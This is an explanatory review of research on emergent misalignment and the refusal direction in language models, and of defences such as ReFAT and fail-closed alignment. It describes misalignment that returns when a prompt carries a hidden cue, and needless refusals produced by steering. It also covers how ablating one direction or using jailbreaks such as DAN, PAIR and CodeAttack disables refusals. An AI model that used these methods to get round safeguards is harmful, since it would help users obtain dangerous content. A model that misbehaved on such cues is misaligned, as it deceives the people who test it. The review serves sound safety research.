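Two of the methods have not come up yet. A KL penalty discourages the model from giving next-token probabilities that differ from the original's. LDIFS penalises any change in the activations at selected layers, without singling out a persona. For good data, the team added harmless questions and answers equal to 5% of the training set, chosen either at random or by a score:

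score = (loss in misaligned models − loss in the aligned model) / (loss in the aligned model + a small constant)

A high score means the aligned model assigns the answer a much higher probability than misaligned models do. The team reasoned that a model shifting towards a bad persona would predict such answers poorly, so including them should discourage that shift. They also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the models less coherent.

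The results in the table are averages over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a smaller Qwen model learned maths by reinforcement learning. The model scored 66.3% before this training.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Maths accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
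| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| Evil persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | Not tested |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Random good data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
| Selected good data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | Not tested |

A high figure in the fourth column means the model learned to give the bad legal advice in its training data. This counts in a defence's favour here, because a company that offers fine-tuning needs a defence that still lets customers teach a model new behaviour. Selected good data met that need best, preventing nearly as much broad misalignment as the persona vector while still letting the models learn what was in their training data. The difference between 0.8% and 1.0% means little, since each score came from a single training run.

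The persona vector had a clear advantage in coherence and didn't hurt supervised training on harmless tasks. Models trained with it did better than usual on questions in Faroese. But it ruined reinforcement learning, probably because a model then learns from answers it writes itself, and the steering distorts those answers. At a lower strength, the model finished at 66.0%, so it had learned nothing. The KL penalty's weakness was that it prevented the model from learning an artificial arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings.

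Inoculation did much worse here than in Tan's experiments, but Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. BLOCK-EM balanced safety and learning better than inoculation, preventative steering, steering after training and a KL penalty. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared them in an 8-billion-parameter model, where inoculation may be unusually weak, and did not include good data, the strongest behavioural defence.

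### How much did the latents contribute?

BLOCK-EM depends on the latents, which re-alignment did not use. Access to activations is not enough by itself, since LDIFS penalised every change to them and had no effect on average. BLOCK-EM and preventative steering gave researchers control over what a model learns because they knew which parts of the activations to protect. Neither method has shown an overall advantage over adding a small amount of well-chosen good data.

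The idea of a persona has been more widely useful than the latents themselves. Kaczér's team used it to decide which good data to add, although their score needs only the probabilities that models assign to text. Tan and colleagues explain inoculation similarly. In their account, training data that suggests malicious intent shifts the model away from its usual assistant persona, unless the prompt accounts for the malice. Testing such a prompt doesn't require looking inside the model.

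But people could have thought of either fix without OpenAI's measurements. Evans had proposed a shift in persona as the explanation before OpenAI found the latents, and the experiment most like inoculation, in which users requested insecure code for educational purposes, came even earlier. The measurements did make the persona explanation more credible, and may have encouraged people to build on it.

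### Misalignment that returns on cue

All these comparisons depend on tests that can miss misalignment. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that three behavioural fixes can leave what they call conditional misalignment, where a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data.

They first mixed insecure code with harmless chat data. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a way of storing text in a program. With this instruction, 25.0% of answers were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% in a model whose training data was only 20% insecure code.

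The cue doesn't have to involve programming. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the 20% that contained fish also contained poison. It then answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Further training on good data left much less misalignment behind. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it. Wang and colleagues used only 120 good examples. Their near-zero misalignment score on the standard prompts doesn't show whether such brief retraining also protects against cues such as the Python instruction.

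Inoculation had the most surprising failures. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code became misaligned when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code. In another test, the researchers trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using a prompt about playing unexpected characters. Most of these models called themselves Hitler nearly every time when given that prompt but rarely or never without it, compared with 31% of the time for models without inoculation. Some also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

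Training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, as reinforcement learning does, reduced conditional misalignment. With the exact inoculation prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time instead of 22%, and with harmless variants of the prompt it gave none. The same approach did not help much in Qwen3-32B. Training on written reasoning as well as answers also reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it.

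Dubiński and colleagues tested only behavioural fixes, so it is unclear whether preventative steering or BLOCK-EM would leave fewer hidden triggers. But internal methods may help developers find the triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice while giving them the "malicious, evil" instruction. In the 7-billion-parameter version, misalignment averaged 1.2% with no instruction and 48.1% when they restored the "malicious, evil" instruction.

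They then tried a range of other instructions. For each, they recorded the model's activation just before it began to answer and measured how similar it was to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. They compared this measure with a behavioural baseline, which used a separate text-comparison model to score how similar in meaning the new instruction was to the inoculation prompt.

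| Model | Rank correlation with misalignment: activations | Rank correlation with misalignment: text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Similarity in activations predicted the misbehaviour better than similarity in text in both models. The advantage was larger for models inoculated against writing in capitals, where text similarity did slightly worse than chance. Text similarity was a weak baseline there, though, because the test included instructions not to use capitals, which resemble the inoculation prompt in wording but ask for the opposite. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer at which activations predicted best, which favours activations in the comparison, and they did not alter the activations to test whether the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

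The stronger behavioural baseline is to try each instruction and read the answers. Kwon and colleagues had to do this anyway to check their predictions, generating 50 answers to every question. Comparing activations takes less computing because the model doesn't have to write anything, so a developer could use it to sort through thousands of possible triggers and test the most suspicious first.

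## How far does a single internal direction explain refusal and its failures?

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that a chat model refuses a request when its activations extend far enough along a particular direction. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. If they are right, removing the direction should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

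### Deriving the direction

Chat models wrap every request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on the template tokens after the request, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer and each of these tokens, they computed

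r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Averaging mostly cancels out what is peculiar to each request, such as its subject, and leaves what separates the two sets.

This produces many candidates. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so it has 160. The team chose between them using 32 more requests of each kind and a quick measure of refusal. If P is the probability that the answer starts with a token typical of the model's refusals (for Llama 3, the "I" of "I cannot"), the measure is

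log(P / (1 − P))

The refusal score is 0 at even odds and positive when a refusal is more likely than not. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate direction whose ablation lowered this score most on harmful requests. They also required that adding the direction raise the score above 0 on harmless requests, that ablating it barely change the model's predictions on those requests, and that it come from the first 80% of the layers, which excludes directions that merely stop the model from writing "I".

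This procedure finds the one direction that works best, without testing whether others would work too. The team describe their paper as closer to an "existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

### Removing it and adding it

Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. With the direction ablated, they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. The team also measured how often six of the models gave harmful answers to 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench.

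| Model | Unaltered | Direction removed, usual system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt, which is text the developer places before each conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, the largest Llama 2 rarely gave harmful answers even without its refusal direction, so something other than the direction can also keep a model from complying. Arditi and colleagues first speculated that the altered model was simply following the prompt's instructions, but their later analysis suggests that the prompt's wording is not the whole reason.

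Removing the direction changed little else. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and maths changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This is possibly because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss. The finding also made it easier to remove safeguards from models whose weights are public.

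To test the opposite effect, the team added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests. The models then refused requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". The size of the effect varied by model. On the 32 harmless validation requests, the average refusal measure after adding the direction was 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a 99.95% chance of opening with a refusal token. In Llama 3 70B it was 0.13, or about 53%.

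The team used a crude test that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". When they asked an altered Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it gave evidence that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. They therefore had a separate model judge whether each answer to a harmful request was unsafe. This check makes the ablation results more trustworthy than the results of adding the direction.

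### How one jailbreak weakens the signal

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The behavioural theory in *Jailbroken* does not explain what the suffix changes inside the model.

Arditi and colleagues tested how a jailbreak suffix changes activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. They ran 128 harmful requests unaltered, with a suffix that worked as a jailbreak, and with random text of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the unaltered requests and with random text, but with the jailbreak suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

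They then examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. Normally these heads draw mainly on the tokens of the harmful request. With the suffix present, the heads drew on its tokens instead, even though the harmful request was still in the prompt, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell.

This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence comes from one suffix in one small model. The team measured the signal but did not restore it to see whether refusal came back, so the drop might accompany the jailbreak without causing it. They also note that other researchers found adversarial suffixes barely affect a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be correct if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

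### Does the direction represent harm or refusal?

The original subtraction can't distinguish a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations reflects both what the user asked for and what the model was about to do. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

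Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the full prompt, which ends with template tokens. They had noticed that models refuse much less often without these template tokens, which suggests that refusal forms partly at those tokens.

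Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model represents harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. When the model answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests that the model answers. When the model refused a harmless request, the activations first resembled those for other harmless requests and then those for refused ones. The harmfulness direction, derived from the token at the end of the request, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2.

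Steering towards either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the two do different jobs. The team therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request in question | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | None | No |
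| Making a cake | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Making a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Making a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Making a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Making a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

They interpret this as evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction produces words of refusal without changing that assessment. The cake example with refusal steering does not establish this, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical word of refusal. The bomb example is better evidence, because a direction that represented harm should not make a model deny that a bomb could cause harm, but a direction that promotes words like "No" would. The strongest evidence is that steering towards harmfulness made the model answer "Certainly" for the cake, which is the opposite of a refusal.

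A LessWrong reader objected that a model that answers "No" has not refused, since a real refusal would decline the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the term "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by prompting refusal words. If so, adding the direction could make a model produce the phrases Arditi's team counted even if the model had made no deeper decision to decline. Gemma's answer about yoga gave a reason as well as a stock phrase, but a model that has already begun to refuse may then invent a reason.

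### Three jailbreaks and three internal patterns

Separating the harmfulness and refusal signals allows a more detailed account of jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong. In *HARC* (July 2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues measured both signals for three well-known attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the pattern in successful attacks at layer 27 of Llama's 32, before the model starts its answer.

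| Attack | Method | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| PAIR | Rewords the request | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as program code | Low | Low |

The DAN jailbreak fits the single-direction explanation well, since the refusal signal falls and the model complies. CodeAttack also fits, but its prompts also produce nearly the same harmfulness signal as harmless prompts. PAIR is a problem for the explanation because the model still answers when the refusal signal is high.

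The patterns also loosely match the two behavioural causes that *Jailbroken* proposes. A persona makes following instructions conflict with avoiding harm, and the harmfulness signal remains. Putting the request in program code may take it outside what safety training covered, which would explain why neither signal appears. The internal measurements thus distinguish failures that look the same in the model's behaviour, but they don't explain why one rewording works and another fails.

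The choice of layer may partly explain the trouble with PAIR. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. Arditi's team took its direction for the closely related Llama 3 8B from layer 12, where the two signals may be hard to tell apart. PAIR could therefore weaken the signal that Arditi's team identified and still leave a different refusal signal high at layer 27. The experiment did not change the signals during the attacks, so it can't show which one caused the model to comply.

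Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the models wrote their answers. Both signals became strong again for DAN and PAIR, and rose moderately for CodeAttack. They interpret this as the model recognising harmful content while writing it, but too late to stop. The activations may only reflect the harmful text already in the answer, because the team derived the harmfulness direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes it easier to find a recovery in the signal.

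### Cones of refusal directions

Even refusal alone may be controlled by more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used optimisation to search for directions that pass both of Arditi's tests while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible. The directions it found had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. This suggests that the difference-in-means direction encodes something besides refusal.

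They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They start with several directions b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles, and consider every mixture

r = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … , where no weight w is negative

These mixtures form a cone. With two starting directions, the cone contains every direction between them, spanning a quarter of a circle. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested how well ablating each one got the model to answer harmful requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

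Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one, another often became weaker in later layers, because those layers depend on the output of earlier ones. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still controlled refusal, although each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement, which is good evidence that the independent directions affect partly separate mechanisms.

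Optimisation might find directions that disrupt refusal even if the model never uses them. To check, the team created adversarial suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions. These jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. The model's input can therefore affect this direction, but the team had also optimised the suffixes to produce compliant answers, so they may have worked partly by other means. The search for directions also used example answers that the team had generated with the original refusal direction, which may have limited how different the new directions could be.

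Several directions can each pass Arditi's tests of necessity and sufficiency, even if none is the whole mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when three signals add up to more than 5, and a harmful request produces 2 units of each. Removing any one signal leaves 4 units, so the model answers. If a harmless request produces none of these signals, adding 6 units of any one makes the model refuse.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

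Models also decline requests that are not dangerous. In February 2026, Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of requests that models decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, tasks beyond its abilities, and requests too incomplete to answer. For each category, they derived a direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

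In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences between categories. The safety categories were more similar to each other than to the categories for incomplete or impossible requests. Zhao's group had found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across types of harm, but that harmfulness directions varied more. *Harmfulness directions in olmo* likewise reports that types of harm share a structured space without converging on one direction.

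Joad and colleagues then steered each model with every direction, using 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. They chose the prompts so that the unaltered model refused half of each set. The table gives some of the results for Gemma.

| Source of the direction | Strength 30: should refuse | Strength 30: harmless | Strength 60: should refuse | Strength 60: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
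| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95% | 38% | 100% | 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 38% | 94% | 47% |
| Help with crimes | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional advice | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

At strength 100, Gemma refused nearly everything, whichever direction the team used. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob. But results at that strength exaggerate the similarity, because any two interventions that make a model refuse everything will look alike. Lower strengths give better evidence. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced almost the same trade-off at strength 60 as the crime direction did at 30. The direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception. At the strengths used for the other models, it raised correct refusals only to 65% in Llama 3 8B and left them at 50% in Qwen 7B.

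The choice of direction had a larger effect on the wording. When asked for help stealing from an old woman, a model steered with the direction for questions that treat it as a person replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. With a general safety direction, it replied that theft was illegal and immoral.

### How different directions can share a core

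Ablation gave a different result from steering. On a common set of prompts that each model normally refused, removing a direction derived from a single category turned at most 14% of refusals into answers in Gemma, at most 39% in Llama, and between 1% and 74% in Qwen. But removing one direction that Joad and colleagues derived from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81% of refusals into answers in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

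A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the activation for a refused request in category 1 contains c + s₁, where c is common to all refusals and s₁ is specific to that category. For category 2 it contains c + s₂, and so on. If all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the direction for category 1 is (c + s₁)/√2. Its cosine similarity with the direction for any other category is 0.5, which is in the middle of the range Joad's team found.

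Steering with any category's direction adds some of c, and researchers can increase the strength until there is enough to cause a refusal. Ablation has no such setting. Removing category 1's direction from a category 2 activation leaves

(c + s₂) − ½(c + s₁) = ½c + s₂ − ½s₁

so half of the common part survives, and the model may still refuse. Averaging the directions from all 11 categories keeps c but reduces each specific part to an eleventh of its size. Ablating this average removes c completely:

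(c + s₂) − (c + (s₁ + … + s₁₁)/11) = s₂ − (s₁ + … + s₁₁)/11

Real activations are messier than this, but sparse autoencoders provide some evidence that different categories of refusal share a core. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 latents were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. However, ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, which would create some overlap by itself. In a stronger test, steering with the combined directions of a category's top ten latents increased refusals, while steering with random latents had a much weaker effect.

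### What remains of the original claim

The claim that has held up best is that researchers can control most refusals of harmful requests with one well-chosen direction. Cones do not contradict this, because they show only that other directions can also control refusals. The choice of direction still matters. In Joad's study, the safety direction most similar to Arditi's turned only 2% of Gemma's refusals into answers on the common set of prompts, about two-thirds of which concerned safety or content policy. This is hard to reconcile with Arditi's result, or with the statement in Joad's study that ablating the safety direction made refusals collapse in the safety categories. One possible reason is that Arditi's team searched every layer and template token for the most effective direction, while Joad's team used one fixed layer and token for all of Gemma's categories.

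The evidence is weaker for the claim that a model has only one refusal mechanism, or that the direction represents its judgement of harm. A single direction can explain jailbreaks that weaken the refusal signal, but not those, like PAIR, that appear to leave it strong. The successful explanations came after people already knew that the attacks worked. By the standard used for personas, the refusal direction has provided causal control, but these experiments do not show that using it to predict which new jailbreaks will succeed is better than trying them.

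## Did the refusal direction help make models harder to jailbreak?

If jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal, measuring that signal might show which jailbreaks will succeed. The most direct evidence concerns adversarial suffixes, which often work on requests other than the one they were designed for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied when this transfer happens in four chat models. Three measurements based on the refusal direction accounted for 19 to 69% of the variation in success, depending on the model. The most important was usually how far the suffix moved the activation away from the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one, as scored by a separate text model, accounted for less than 1%.

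Similarity in meaning is a weak baseline, though. In the same data, differences between individual requests and between individual suffixes accounted for most of the variation, because some requests are easy to jailbreak and some suffixes work widely. A tester learns this only by trying them, but can measure the direction for an untried suffix. However, Ball and colleagues fitted their statistical model to known results and did not predict new ones. Their measurement also requires running the model on the full prompt, and at that point it is more reliable to generate an answer and read it.

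### Why refusals fail in some languages

Models refuse less reliably in languages with little training text. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra tested this in *Minionese* (July 2026) with 385 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in 18 languages. When they simply translated the harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of them in the languages with the most training text, such as English and Spanish, but more than 70% in the two groups of languages with the least. Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B followed a similar pattern.

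Earlier work had found that a refusal direction taken from English also controls refusal in other languages, so the languages seem to share a mechanism. Ifebi and colleagues propose that this mechanism often receives too weak a signal. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal. In some of the languages with the least training text, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the probe did little better than chance in the late layers.

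This explanation is more detailed than "less training text, less safety", but it came after the failures were known, and the simpler rule already predicts most of the pattern. Swahili is the exception, because its failure rate was much higher than expected for its group. Its harmful and harmless requests were also unusually hard to separate along the refusal direction. An auditor who measured this separation first might have tested Swahili sooner, although giving the model the requests in Swahili would have revealed the problem anyway.

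In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger harmfulness signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal, but in Qwen they tended to have a stronger one. The failure rates count every answer that isn't a refusal, so some "failures" may have been useless or confused answers.

### Forecasting which fine-tuned models will fail

Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, even when the data is harmless. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on just ten harmful examples. As training went on, the model's activations on harmful requests moved away from the original refusal directions, and jailbreaks succeeded more often. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal direction itself also turns during fine-tuning on reasoning problems and ordinary chat, most sharply early in training.

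In both cases, the internal change accompanied the loss of refusals. Neither result shows that measuring it gives earlier or better warning than testing the model on a few hundred harmful requests after each stage of training.

Developers can also forecast the damage from the model's behaviour before training starts. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to a shift from the original model's caution to ordinary answering, not to the subject matter of the training instructions. If this is right, anyone who can prompt the original model and read the training data can check for the risk by seeing whether the model tends to refuse the training instructions and whether the data answers them. When the training data contained refusals instead of answers, none of 520 harmful requests succeeded after training.

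Testing one version of a model can also predict how another will behave. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the same safety training to make two versions of each of 75 base models, all with a billion parameters. Only the order of the training examples differed between the two versions. They then tried over 3,000 jailbreak prompts on all 150 versions.

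| What two models share | Correlation between their failures, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| Pre-training data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A developer who has tested one version of a base model can therefore predict the results for another very accurately, at least when their safety training is this similar. A prediction based on the refusal direction would have to be more accurate to add anything, and nobody has yet shown that it can be.

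### Training a model to refuse without its refusal feature

The refusal direction has been more useful for designing defences. Three months after Arditi's team published its finding, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks depend on weakening the signal along this direction, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (September 2024). They took prompts from four attacks that had jailbroken three models, then reset the models' activations along the refusal direction to their usual value for harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks stopped working.

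The original study of a single suffix did not include this causal test. The test is still not conclusive, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Restoring the direction might therefore block an attack that had worked in some other way.

Yu and colleagues used the finding to build a training method called ReFAT. Conventional adversarial training searches for attacks that work on the current model and trains the model to resist them, which takes a lot of computing. ReFAT instead imitates an attack by removing the refusal feature from the model's activations on some of the harmful training requests, while still training the model to refuse. Because fine-tuning changes the activations, the team recalculated the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also trained the model on harmless requests without removing the feature.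 The finished model runs without any intervention.

The table shows the average success rate of the four attacks. The last column shows the number of forward passes (running the model) and backward passes (working out how to adjust its weights) per update.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% | – |
| Refusal examples only | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% | 1 / 1 |
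| Adversarial changes to the input's numbers | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 1.5 / 1 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because those models were trained on the same refusal data without the ablation. In Llama 3, the refusal data alone barely helped, while ReFAT halved the attack success rate. ReFAT's advantage over the other form of adversarial training was smaller, but ReFAT needed far less compute. It also caused few extra refusals. Llama 3 complied with 97.6% of safe requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 97.2% before ReFAT.

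Some attacks still succeeded, often by getting the model to answer in another language or in very informal English. The team calculated the feature from ordinary English instructions, so it may not have captured how the model detects harm in other languages or styles.

### Keeping the direction in place during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning rotates the refusal direction, a developer can penalise that change. Du and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when an activation's component along the original direction rises or falls, much as BLOCK-EM does for misalignment latents. A strong penalty throughout training preserved refusals but made the model worse at learning its new task, so they removed the penalty after the first part of training. This worked better but took longer.

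Researchers fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and general conversation, then tested them with two sets of direct harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. SWAT, the strongest competing method, shifts more of the early learning to parts of the model where changes harm safety least.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
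| Ordinary | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| With 1,000 safety examples | 35.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| With the penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| SWAT with safety examples | 24.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Penalty with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

In Llama 2, the penalty worked better than adding safety examples, and combining the two worked best. Accuracy on the reasoning task was 67.0%, slightly above the 66.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. In the other two models, the advantage over SWAT with safety examples was only two or three percentage points. These rates come from a crude search for stock refusal phrases.

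Asif and Amiri apply the same idea to several refusal directions. Their method freezes the original weights and learns small edits to the activations, and it penalizes any part of an edit that lies along those directions. They report that jailbreaks succeed about as rarely after fine-tuning as before, and that the model performs competitively on the new tasks.

A defence may not need to target the refusal direction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a method that preserves the original model's preferences between responses and reinforces its refusals. Harmful fine-tuning turned the model's harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4° without this defence and 20.4° with it, so protecting the behaviour also protected much of the internal structure. Learning not to refuse may cause some of the drift that other researchers try to prevent, as well as result from it.

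### Fewer needless refusals

A simpler defence is to add the refusal direction whenever the model runs, but this also makes it refuse harmless requests. Joad and colleagues instead ablated a safety direction. Needless refusals fell towards zero, but the model also stopped making many of the refusals it should have made. It still declined about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, were beyond its abilities or treated it as a person.

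Conditional steering tries to avoid the trade-off by using two directions. The system uses one to detect whether a request belongs to a category the developer wants the model to refuse, and adds the other, the refusal direction, only if the detection signal is strong enough. The method's success depends mostly on detection. If a jailbreak also hides that the request is harmful, the system may not turn the steering on.

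Chua and colleagues propose training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a request the model represents as harmful also activates refusal. This should help most against persona jailbreaks, because they lower only the refusal signal.

### Fail-closed alignment

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (February 2026), Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is "fail-open", like an electronic lock that opens during a power cut. Ablating one well-chosen direction is enough to disable refusal, and all six jailbreaks they studied weakened that direction. They propose making refusal "fail-closed" by training a model to refuse in several independent ways, so that an attack on one leaves others working.

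The method repeats four steps, ten times in all:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Remove this direction and all those found in earlier rounds from the activations on harmful requests, at every layer and token.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests despite the removal.
4. Alongside this, train it on 4,700 harmless requests with nothing removed, keeping its predictions close to the original model's.

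The second step extends ordinary ablation. If q₁, q₂ and so on are directions at right angles that together cover all those found so far, then

h' = h − (q₁·h)q₁ − (q₂·h)q₂ − …

ReFAT removes one refusal feature at a time, so a model might learn to rely on another feature and later return to the first. This method keeps the earlier directions blocked, so the model can reduce its training loss only by finding another way to refuse.

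Coalson and Hong tested this on Llama 3 8B by ablating the ten directions cumulatively. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to only 1%. It rose from 0% to 97% in a simpler version that had blocked only the newest direction in each training round. The simpler version had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but the remaining ones did not preserve refusal when others were ablated.

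The last round of training had rewarded the model for refusing with all ten directions removed, which makes the 1% less surprising. Something other than those ten directions must have been producing the refusals. In the finished model, the first five directions were active on harmful requests but the last five were barely active, so the model did not simply learn ten redundant directions. The researchers suspect that later rounds created nonlinear mechanisms that their search could not find.

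The trained Llama 3 did less well in a separate ablation test. Removing a refusal direction found by averaging activations left its failure rate at 0%, but removing one found by optimisation raised it to 17%. In the original model, the same two ablations gave failure rates of 92% and 93%.

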